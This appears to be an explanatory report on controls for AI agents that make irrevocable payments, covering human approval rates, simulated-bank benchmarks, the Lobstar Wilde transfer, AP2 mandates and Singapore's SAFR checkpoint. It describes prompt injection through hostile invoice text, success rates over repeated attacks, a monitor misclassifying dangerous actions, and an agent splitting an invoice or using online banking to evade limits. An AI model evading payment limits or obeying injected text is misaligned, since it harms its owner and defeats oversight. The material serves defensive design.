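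Suppose the furniture maker tells its bank not to pay the timber supplier, and an AI agent working for the bank pays the supplier's overdue invoice anyway. Under New York law, a supplier that knew nothing of the mistake could probably keep the money. If the invoice were not due for another two weeks, the 2022 decision would give the bank a stronger claim to get it back.

### The $81 trillion credit

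In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A sanctions filter had blocked four payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

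A second employee, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error. Fortune (2025) reported that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and that the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

Citigroup could reverse the $81 trillion credit because no money had left the bank. The bank said that the error was an entry between two of its own ledger accounts, and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The error was about 90,000 times as large as the Revlon payment, but the bank reported no effect on itself or the customer.

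Human approval failed in both 2020 and 2024, and each time an employee found the mistake afterwards by comparing the bank's records. The bank could undo the 2024 error by correcting its own books, but to undo the 2020 error it needed the consent of hundreds of lenders or a court order.

The 2024 error is a poor test of the bank's other controls because Citigroup could not have paid out $81 trillion. If the employee had left in only two extra zeros, the customer would have received $28,000, an amount that might have passed every limit.

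Both errors also began with people using awkward software. An AI agent that sends orders directly to a bank's payment interface would avoid a field full of zeros, but it could still misread an invoice and order the wrong amount. It could also repeat the mistake across many payments, whereas each of Citigroup's errors came from one unusual transaction.

### How often people catch a bad request

Two famous failures can't show how often approvers miss errors, because payments that an approver stops don't lead to court cases. The best recent figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent.

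A high acceptance rate may mean that people approve without reading or that the requests were sound. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, but says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate would be even less informative for payments. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, someone who judges every payment correctly approves 99.9 percent of them, barely less than the 100 percent approved by someone who reads nothing.

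To measure how many bad requests people catch, someone has to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check that uses an AI model to block risky actions. These were the results:

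| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 percent. Using both would have caught only 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just 5 percent of the commands that the automated check missed. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise.

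The testers also rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These figures may understate how well a finance manager would do. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code or money at risk, and a manager asked to release $2 million has more reason to look closely. But a bad payment can be harder to recognise than a dangerous command. The command's text shows what it will do, whereas a request to pay the timber supplier $20,000 looks the same whether or not the company has already paid the invoice.

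Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it used the results to support making the automated check the default in its product. Its earlier tests were less favourable to the check, which missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An automated payment check could make the same kind of mistake, for example by treating approval of one invoice as approval of the next. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

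### What a weak check can save

A check that misses most errors still prevents some losses. At the earlier error rate of one payment in a thousand, an approver who caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6 percent (*d* in the loss formula) would save an average of $2.72 on each $20,000 payment and $272 on each $2 million payment. For large payments that nobody can recover, that saving may easily justify a few minutes of a manager's time.

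Citigroup's record is consistent with this argument but can't prove it. According to an internal report that Lake describes, the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In each, the bank processed a wrong amount but got the money back. The figures exclude errors that a checker stopped, so they don't measure how much worse the bank would have done without checkers.

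The savings shrink if people take less care because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. A maker might enter a payment more hastily, and a company might give its agent higher limits because a manager approves every payment. If the manager then misses most errors, the company could lose more than it would have with low limits and no approval.

The form of an approval request may matter too. Claude Code's users rejected only 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action, but 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Users probably rejected some plans because of preference rather than safety, but a plan at least gives them something to disagree with. The Citibank checker wanted to send money out of the bank, and the warning on his screen only had him confirm that.

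## AI agents that sent money without approval: tests and an incident

The loss calculations so far have used a hypothetical error rate of one wrong payment in a thousand. The value of any approver depends on that rate. Since 2024, researchers have given AI agents payment tools in simulated banks and shops, let them pay without approval, and counted the wrong payments.

An agent's wrong payments have three main causes. Someone can manipulate the agent, for example by putting hostile text in an invoice so that the agent pays a thief. The agent can misread what its owner wants, for example by paying a timber invoice in full when the manager meant to dispute half of it. It can also make a plain mistake, such as paying the wrong amount, the wrong account or the same invoice twice. Most of the tests measure manipulation, so there is less evidence on the other two causes.

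### AgentDojo's simulated bank

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in four simulated settings, one of them a bank. In the bank setting, the agent had 11 tools for work such as making transactions and summarising statements. Its owner gave it 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. The researchers also wrote nine goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every goal, which made 144 banking cases. They placed hostile text where the agent would read it while doing the owner's task.

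The researchers scored the results with ordinary code that inspected the agent's answer and the simulated accounts. One function checked whether the agent had completed the owner's task, and another checked whether it had carried out the attacker's goal. The researchers didn't use an AI model for scoring, because text that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

Across all four settings, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69 percent of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and carried out the attacker's goal in 48 percent of the attacked cases. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78 percent and 34 percent. Command R+, a weaker model, carried out the attacker's goal in only 1 percent of cases, but it completed only a quarter of its owner's tasks. Weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

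The most effective defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside material, so an agent that only had to summarise emails had no tool for sending them. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5 percent of cases. It fails when the owner's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, as they did in 17 percent of cases. For example, an agent that pays bills always needs the payment tool, which an attacker would also use to send money.

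### Hostile text in newer tests

Laboratories now report much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, which cut the failure rate from about one attack in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office work. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2 percent of cases after 15 attempts.

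The number of attempts matters because anyone can email an invoice to a company, and a thief can send hundreds. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent of the time with them.

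If each attack on Astra had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, a thief who tried 100 times would have about a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this overstates the risk, because at least one of 200 independent attempts at 17.8 percent each would almost certainly have succeeded. A model that resists an attack once is more likely to resist similar ones.

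The attack success rate also depends on where the hostile text is. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, reran AgentDojo on 13 models and put identical text either in the information a tool returned or in the tool's description. Moving the text to the description raised the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 8.8 to 74.6 percent, but lowered it against GPT-4.1 from 54.9 to 6.8 percent. In the banking tasks, the move changed which model looked safer in 55 percent of model pairs. A company that tests only one placement could easily choose an agent that is more vulnerable to the other.

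The attacks in these tests came from researchers or their software, but *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Contestants tried to persuade a simulated bank's agent to pay the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models. When the rules allowed payments only to listed recipients, the models paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18 percent), and five models never did.

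This rate depends heavily on who was attacking. All 140 payments came from 24 of the contest's 790 relevant sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the automatic payment check featured in the study, but the 140 payments come from runs without that check.

### Paying twice and paying too much

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The payments were real and settled in a digital dollar on Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that records transfers without a bank). Each agent had a budget and had to submit an expense report. Some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, quoted more than their listed price, or imitated another seller. Code compared every payment with the quotes, the deliveries and the expense report.

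| Model | Tasks with a payment or budget error |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% |
| Beam 1.0 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% |

Such an error occurred in 119 of the 960 runs. The agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and they paid above the listed price in 60 of 343 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

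The sellers in this test were dishonest, but an honest supplier could trigger the same mistake by sending a reminder for an invoice the furniture maker has already paid. In both cases, the agent errs by not checking its own records.

However, an error in this test isn't always a financial loss. In one task, a seller asked Sonnet for a second payment of a tenth of a cent, and Sonnet paid. Opus refused and bought the same data from another seller for one cent. Sonnet failed the task and Opus passed, although Opus had spent more in total. Whether a model that pays a tenth of a cent twice would also pay $20,000 twice is unclear. Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company runs the service through which the test accessed the models.

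### Ambiguous instructions

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports a test more relevant to misread intent. The paper concerns requests such as depositing all of a user's digital dollars at a named exchange, where the agent must work out the network and the route. The test used four models and 60 deliberately difficult cases. Adding safety rules raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points for two models that tended to go ahead with transfers. They added only about 3 points for a more cautious model, which already declined to act on ambiguous requests.

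A cautious agent could therefore prevent some misreadings by asking its owner what an instruction means. If a manager at the furniture maker writes "settle up with the timber people", the agent can ask whether that includes the disputed invoice. This involves a person only when there is something to decide, but it depends on the agent noticing the ambiguity, and an agent that is confident in the wrong reading will pay without asking.

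### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency with a market value of more than $400,000. Its owner, the software engineer Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a social media account, a wallet containing $50,000 and permission to spend the money freely. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money.

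On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $310 in Solana's own currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent replied with a transfer of 52.4 million LOBSTAR, worth about $441,788 at the market price, HodlFM reported. Pash traced the mistake through these steps:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name in one of its tool calls exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, and the agent lost everything it had not saved to a file.
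2. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million of them.
3. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for the stranger.
4. It checked its balance only after the purchase, and took the whole 52 million for what it had just bought.
5. It sent them all.

By Pash's account, the agent simply sent the wrong amount. The stranger's story may well have been false, but the stranger asked for a gift of the size Pash allowed, and the agent sent about 1,400 times as much. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who instead blamed a decimal or interface error. Pash's explanation is probably better because he had access to the agent's records, but he also gained from the publicity. Some users suspected a stunt, according to MEXC's *5 Things We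 Know About the AI Bot* (2026), though the public ledger does record the transfer.

ForkLog valued the lost tokens at about $250,000, but that may be too high, because selling 5 percent of a small token's supply would push its price down. The stranger sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, and there is no report that any were returned. The agent's wallet still held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, because the publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR and the agent earned new income from a fee on each trade.

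### What would differ at a bank

An instant payment by the furniture maker's agent would be just as fast and irrevocable, and the agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it crashes halfway through the day's invoices and restarts without a record of what it has paid, it may pay some of them again.

But Lobstar Wilde had no bank between it and the network. An American bank that kept FedNow's default limit of $100,000 would have blocked a payment of $441,788, and a British bank could have held it on suspicion of fraud. If the payment had gone through, the sender's bank could have requested its return. A bank would also have checked the recipient's identity, so the sender could have sued, as Citibank did after its Revlon payment. Pash might also have had a legal claim, but he would first have had to identify who was behind a username and a wallet address.

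The furniture maker can't count on Pash's luck either, since a mistaken payment to a timber supplier earns no trading fees.

### What an approver could have noticed

A person would probably have stopped the Lobstar transfer if the approval screen had shown the request for $310 beside a payment of $441,788. A screen showing only "52.4 million LOBSTAR" might not have helped, especially if the approver had also forgotten the gift from strangers.

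Other wrong payments look normal. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes a seller that passes every identity check, because its web domain, payment address and service are all genuine, but charges 30 percent more than its listed price. In the test by Chen and colleagues, sellers' traps worked 141 times, and 112 of those were repeat charges or prices above the listed price. An approver who saw only the recipient and the amount would have had little reason to object to most of these 112 payments.

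The same is true of many mistakes the furniture maker's agent could make:

| Wrong payment | What the recipient and amount show | What else the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 for a $20,000 invoice | An unusually large payment | The invoice |
| $20,000 to a thief posing as the supplier | Perhaps a new account number | A call to the supplier |
| Second payment of the same invoice | Nothing unusual | The payment history |
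| Invoice above the agreed price | Nothing unusual | The contract or price list |
| Invoice the manager meant to dispute | Nothing unusual | Knowledge of the dispute |
| Timber of the wrong grade, ordered by the agent | Nothing unusual | Knowledge of what the workshop needs |

A program could make the comparisons for the invoice, the payment history and the price list, often more reliably than a tired manager. It might miss the dispute and the wrong grade of timber, because the relevant fact may be something a person knows but nobody has recorded.

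de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, build a general argument on cases like the wrong timber. An agent can have valid authorisation and make a valid payment to an honest seller, who delivers exactly what the agent ordered, and the owner can still lose out because the agent ordered the wrong thing. Their example is a purchasing agent that wrongly decides a $40,000 part meets the specification. No payment system is designed to catch this, since nothing about the payment is irregular.

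Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes checking every payment against limits the owner has signed, but concedes that an agent could still act undesirably within them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains, list misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems. In the simulated bank, more than 99 percent of the payments went to permitted recipients, but Uchibeke warns that this does not make the payments legitimate.

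The argument partly supports human approval, because a workshop manager may be the only one who knows which timber the company wanted. But for this kind of mistake, that manager has to see and approve the order before the agent places it. By the time the invoice arrives, the supplier may have delivered what the agent ordered, and the company may owe the money. Refusing to pay would then only start a dispute with an honest supplier. A finance manager who approves the payment is too late to prevent the mistake and probably knows too little to notice it.

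de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan would instead keep a payment provisional until somebody has verified the result. With an instant payment, that would require a third party to hold the money first, which removes much of the reason for paying instantly.

### What error rate the tests support

The tests do not support any single error rate for ordinary payments by today's agents. They contain far more traps than a normal day's invoices, so their error rates may be too high. The rates may also be too low, because the tests mostly give the agent one short task at a time, which would not reproduce the loss of memory behind the Lobstar transfer.

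The test results support an upper limit on the error rate for particular models on particular tasks. Five models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. A model with a true error rate above about 3.7 percent on such tasks would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all 80 without an error. For a $20,000 payment that nobody checks, this is consistent with an expected loss between almost nothing and about $730. The earlier assumption of one error in a thousand, or $20 per payment, falls within this range, but so do rates 30 times as high. Supporting that assumption with the same confidence would take about 3,000 payments in a row without an error.

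A company could run that test itself. If the furniture maker pays 250 invoices a month, a year of old invoices would be enough. The company could give them to the agent with the payment tool disconnected, then compare the agent's drafts with the payments staff made, after correcting any mistakes in the staff's records. It should include reminders and disputed invoices, and restart the agent halfway through some of the runs. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, even to another from the same developer, because Opus and Sonnet handled repeat charges so differently.

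## Approving limits in advance and checking each payment by machine

A company that has tested its agent on old invoices still has to decide which payments the agent may make without asking anyone. A person could sign a set of limits once, and software could check every payment against them, which is how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works. Or a bank could put a checkpoint between the agent and the payment system that refers only some payments to a person for approval. A group of financial companies and Singapore's central bank proposed such a checkpoint in July 2026.

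### A signed mandate for the timber supplier

AP2 is a common format for messages between agents, sellers and payment companies. It turns a mandate into a digitally signed file. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, the file names who may act and sets the scope, limits and conditions, so the bank relies on what the user agreed to rather than what a model inferred.

In the first version, which Google published in September 2025, the way a user approved a purchase depended on whether they were present. A user who was present saw the final goods and price and signed that exact purchase. A user who expected to be away signed instructions beforehand, such as what to buy, the highest price and an expiry date, and the agent could complete a purchase that met them. A further mandate showed the payment network and the buyer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user had been present.

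Signing an exact purchase counts as approving it before execution, unlike signing instructions beforehand. The first version focused on cards, where a buyer can often dispute a charge later. Because instant payments are irrevocable, the limits have to prevent more of the unwanted payments in advance.

Suppose the furniture maker's owner signs a mandate that lets the agent pay three listed suppliers up to $5,000 each, over FedNow, until the end of the year. The agent then drafts two payments:

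| Check | $4,200 to the timber supplier | $20,000 to the timber supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Is the owner's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the agent named in the mandate? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the recipient's account on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes | No |
| Has the mandate expired? | No | No |
| Result | Software releases the payment | Software refuses it or asks the owner |

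Nobody looks at the $4,200 payment. The $20,000 payment needs a new signature from the owner, who would then be approving that payment alone.

This mandate is ambiguous because "up to $5,000 each" could mean each payment or each supplier. If it means each payment, an agent whose $20,000 payment was refused could split the invoice into four payments of $5,000, and all four would pass. If the owner instead allows each supplier $5,000 a month in total, the agent can't pay out more than $15,000 a month under the mandate. Enforcing that limit requires a running total of each supplier's payments for the month.

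### What each party can verify

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The furniture maker's bank can use the signature to confirm that the mandate came from its customer, and can then compare the order with the limits. Before shipping goods, a seller can use it to confirm that an agent is acting for a real customer. In a dispute, the owner can show what the agent had permission to do.

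No one who checks the signature on a payment mandate can tell from it whether the company owes the money. In a timber purchase, for example, the bank hasn't seen the timber, and the supplier doesn't know that the company's manager plans to dispute half the invoice. An agent that can sign mandates itself can also authorize its own payments, so the owner has to keep the signing key on a device that the agent can't use.

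Davidovic and Tourpe describe a related precaution that some payment companies have already taken. These companies give the agent a token that works with payment methods the user has approved, without showing the agent the card number or login behind them, so a leaked token exposes less than a leaked bank password would.

It is less clear who is responsible for a loss than how the cryptography works. Suppose the agent does split the $20,000 invoice into four payments, and the timber turns out to be rotten. The owner forgot to limit the total, the agent defeated the purpose of the per-payment limit, and the bank may have set its own daily cap too high. The Clifford Chance roundtable notes suggest dividing responsibility between levels of control, such as the wallet that holds the money and the mandate that limits the agent, but say that nobody has settled how.

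### Tying an approval to one exact payment

Even with a careful mandate, a payment order can change between the check and the release of the money. Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists failures in which the login is valid, the message is correctly signed and the mandate exists. The system might release 5,000.00 when someone approved 50.00, or send the approved amount to a different recipient. A program might send an approved payment twice, or make payroll payments with permission granted for invoices.

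Das also includes a change of payment system, which matters because it can affect whether the company can stop a payment. Suppose a manager approves $20,000 to the timber supplier by ACH, counting on the six hours before the file goes out as a chance to cancel. If the agent sends the same amount to the same supplier over FedNow instead, the company loses that chance.

European authentication rules already tie a payer's approval to the amount and the recipient. The draft goes further and ties it to the currency, payment system and purpose as well, and makes it usable only once. The process has five main steps:

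1. The agent drafts an order, which has no effect yet.
2. Software puts the order into a standard form, so that 150 and 150.00 count as the same amount, and computes a digest. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the amount, the recipient or any other important detail.
3. A protected system checks the order against the mandate, the list of blocked recipients and the current rules, and stores evidence of the result.
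4. If the order passes, the system issues a single-use authority for that digest. In the draft's example, the authority covers €150 to one vendor over SEPA Instant and expires after ten seconds.
5. Immediately before the money leaves, the component that releases it compares the live order with the authority. If they match, it uses up the authority and makes the payment. If they don't, no money moves.

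The short expiry time prevents an approved order from sitting in a queue overnight and going out after the bank has blocked the recipient. The ten seconds start only after the order has passed its checks, so a manager could take all afternoon to approve it.

Step 5 is hard to get right because the software may crash. If it crashes after paying but before recording the authority as used, it may pay again when it restarts. Das recommends recording the authority as used and the payment as pending before paying, then recording the payment as made afterward. When the software restarts, it has to read this record before doing anything else. A payment marked as pending may or may not have gone through, so the software would have to check its status with FedNow before trying again.

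Where the last check takes place matters as much as what it compares. Under the draft's definition, a component that an agent can skip isn't the point of release. If the furniture maker runs the check in its accounting software but the agent can also log in to online banking, the agent can bypass the check. The bank is a better place for it, because every payment from the account has to pass through the bank.

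Das suggests that payment companies introduce the check gradually by letting customers attach the authority to an order. Payment companies would reject any order that didn't match its attached authority, and would treat orders without one as they do today. This makes adoption easier, but an agent could avoid the check by leaving the authority off. A company that wanted protection from its own agent would have to instruct its bank to refuse orders without an attached authority.

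Das calls maker-checker "the correct industrial instinct" but considers it slow. Das's design would allow the checker to be a person, a fixed policy or a combination of the two, and orders above a set amount would need a separate, slower approval. Whichever checker is used, each approval covers only the payment approved.

The draft is one inventor's proposal, not an internet standard. Drafts of this kind lapse after six months, and this one expires on 28 February 2027. Das recommends that a bank first try the method on a single payment route and measure mismatches, attempts to reuse an authority, and added delay.

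Like the European rules, the draft's method doesn't catch mistakes that are already in the order. Das acknowledges that a mandate to pay approved vendors doesn't stop an agent from picking the wrong vendor or invoice total. A new order for an invoice the company has already paid would also get its own authority. The draft's sample code checks the mandate, the recipient and the amount, so the mandate would have to include a test for paid invoices.

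### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of companies. PYMNTS lists eight: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. Banks already test models before using them and audit the results afterwards. SAFR adds a check on each action at runtime, the moment when the agent tries to act.

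The agent's proposal reaches the checkpoint in a "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For the timber payment, the envelope might contain the $4,200 payment order, the invoice it pays and the purchase order that the agent matched to that invoice. Four components then deal with the proposal.

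The first check, agent identity, matches the proposal to a registered agent before anything else happens, so an unknown program can't submit payments under a known agent's name. The check can't show that the registered agent is behaving well, because an agent that has just read a forged invoice still has the same identity.

The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from company policies, regulation, product terms and the mandates that users give. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), the SAFR paper separates general controls from controls specific to AI. General controls, such as exposure limits, give a definite yes or no, while AI-specific controls, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence, often produce a probability.

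The disposition engine applies these rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The examples below are hypothetical and assume that the furniture maker's bank runs the checkpoint:

| Outcome | What happens to the payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead | $4,200 to the timber supplier's usual account, matching a purchase order |
| Observe | It goes ahead, with a flag for later review | $4,800 to the same account, more than the supplier usually charges |
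| Escalate | It waits for a person | $4,200 to an account number that changed yesterday |
| Deny | The bank refuses it | $4,200 to a supplier that isn't on the list |

Boksic lists five factors that determine how strict the engine should be: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how new or unusual it is. An instant payment is irrevocable whatever its size, which is a reason for stricter checks.

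When the outcome for a batch payment is "observe", a reviewer can still stop the payment before the file goes out. An instant payment has already gone by the time anyone reads the flag, so observing it is only review after execution. A bank that copied its batch settings to instant payments would therefore lose the ability to stop any payment marked "observe". It should probably escalate many of these payments, or hold them until a second program checks them.

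The last component is the audit log, which nobody can edit without leaving a trace. For each decision, it records the envelope, the mandate, the rules the engine applied, the outcome, the reasons for it and the time each stage took. The log cannot recover money, but an investigator could use it to find out whether the engine failed to enforce a rule or had no rule covering the wrong payment. If a rule was missing, the bank can add it before the agent repeats the mistake with another supplier.

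SAFR also tries to improve how people review the payments escalated to them. Boksic quotes the SAFR paper's criticism that escalation today is "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". The envelope gives the reviewer the proposed action and the evidence together. But if the agent writes the envelope, the reviewer still depends on the agent's account, and the paper warns that a sophisticated attack could make that account false but consistent.

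A bank can reduce this problem by choosing the right type of installation. In one type described by Fintech News Singapore, the agent produces the record itself before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts the agent's requests to outside systems, so it receives the order the agent actually sends, whatever the agent has written about it. Boksic recommends keeping an independent record of this traffic. The advice is sound, although Boksic works for a company that sells software for this purpose. Neither method proves that the invoice behind the order is genuine.

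### The payments case study and SAFR's legal status

Companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, which is the management of a company's cash. According to the one-sentence summary of this case study in the central bank's announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), agents can carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates, which improves efficiency and reduces friction. The announcement does not give the number of payments, the error rate or the share of payments sent to a person. It is evidence that large companies find the design workable, but not that the design catches wrong payments.

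SAFR is not binding, so a bank in Singapore can ignore it without breaking a rule. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS Publishes Agentic AI Safeguards for Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or an indication of future guidance.

Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* predicts that this will change in practice. It points to the central bank's 2018 principles on fairness and ethics in AI and to two later projects, which also began as voluntary work with industry and now influence what the regulator discusses with firms. It advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. The prediction runs against the paper's own disclaimer, but a bank building a payment agent today risks little by preparing for the question.

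Separate guidelines on managing AI risk will cover agents. The central bank consulted on them in November 2025 and was still completing them in August 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that they set expectations for boards and senior managers and for controls throughout an AI system's life. It also reports that SAFR is one possible way to manage what agents do. The guidelines use broad principles rather than fixed technical rules, so a bank may be able to meet them with a different checkpoint.

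Charltons Quantum describes SAFR as the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval, with the approval written as code. This description is accurate for payments the engine executes or denies by itself, but a person still acts as the second reviewer for payments it escalates.

### Fixed rules first, then people for large or risky payments

In Davidovic and Tourpe's three-layer model, AP2 belongs to the middle layer, which checks an agent's proposal against fixed rules before the bottom layer settles the payment. They would put no limits on agents' flexibility in the top layer, where a bad proposal does no harm until something acts on it.

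Davidovic and Tourpe insist on fixed rules in the middle because the same order should always get the same answer. An auditor can then run a disputed payment through the rules again and see why it passed. Developers can make a language model more predictable by reducing the randomness in its output, but Davidovic and Tourpe don't think this is enough, since it doesn't guarantee that anyone could reproduce the decision or explain it in legal terms. People still make the rules, deciding where to set the limits and whom to block.

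SAFR is less strict on this point, because some of its AI-specific controls produce probabilities. The two designs can be compatible if a fixed rule decides what to do with each probability. For example, a fraud model could score the timber payment at 0.85, and a rule could escalate anything above 0.8. It would be easy to explain how the score led to the decision, even if the score itself was hard to explain. Davidovic and Tourpe accept using a model to inform the control, as long as it doesn't authorise the payment.

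They recommend human approval for high-risk and high-value payments in addition to the fixed rules. This would require thresholds, screens where staff can follow the agents' decisions, and a way to override those decisions. These are their own views, not the Fund's official position.

A calculation with the earlier hypothetical rates shows why a threshold makes sense. Suppose the furniture maker pays 250 invoices a month. Of these, 225 are for $5,000 or less and average $1,000, and 25 are larger and average $20,000. One payment in a thousand is wrong, a person catches 60 percent of the errors, and nobody recovers money sent by mistake.

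| | 225 smaller payments | 25 larger payments |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $225,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected monthly loss without approval | $225 | $500 |
| Loss that human approval prevents | $135 | $300 |
| Loss prevented per decision | $0.60 | $12 |

A manager who approves only the larger payments makes a tenth of the decisions and prevents more than two thirds of the loss that approving everything would prevent. If each approval costs $3 of the manager's time, the smaller payments aren't worth reviewing. The manager may also catch a larger share of the errors when reviewing 25 requests instead of 250, since Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

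The threshold shouldn't depend on the amount alone. A $4,200 payment to an account number that arrived by email yesterday is more likely to be wrong than the thousandth $20,000 payment to an old supplier. If one in 50 payments like the first is fraudulent, the same manager would prevent an expected loss of about $50 by checking it. The term "high-risk" covers payments like this, which "high-value" can miss, and the five SAFR factors are a reasonable starting point for defining it.

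Davidovic and Tourpe also want kill switches to interrupt agents, because a person who approves single payments may not notice a pattern across hundreds. A good switch works in stages, so that a false alarm doesn't hold up the payroll. A bank might first stop an agent's payments to new recipients, then all its instant payments, and finally all its payments. The switch is also a target, since a thief who can trigger it can shut down a company's payments. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore advise spreading such controls across the payment system instead of relying on a single one.

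They count human approval itself among the risks, because a delayed payment can leave a company or bank short of cash elsewhere.

### When a wrong payment passes every rule

Suppose the agent pays the timber supplier's $4,200 invoice on Monday, then pays it again on Thursday after the supplier's office sends an automatic reminder. Every control works, but the second payment still goes through, even though the supplier is no longer owed the money. The supplier is on the list, the amount is under the limit and the mandate is valid. The checkpoint recognises the agent, and the bank releases exactly the order the software approved.

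People who favour human approval can fairly object that rules check whether the agent was allowed to pay, not whether it should have paid. Adding more rules doesn't solve this, because whoever writes them has to anticipate each mistake.

Better rules can answer much of this objection, though. The Thursday payment passed because nobody had written a rule that the company pays each invoice only once. A limit of $5,000 a month for the supplier would also have stopped it. In the test by Chen and colleagues, a program with the payment history and the price list could have caught 112 of the 141 traps that worked (79 percent). That figure overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because the researchers designed the traps and so knew what to look for. A dishonest seller could also put a new invoice number on the second request, and the program would then have to check whether there had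 been a second delivery.

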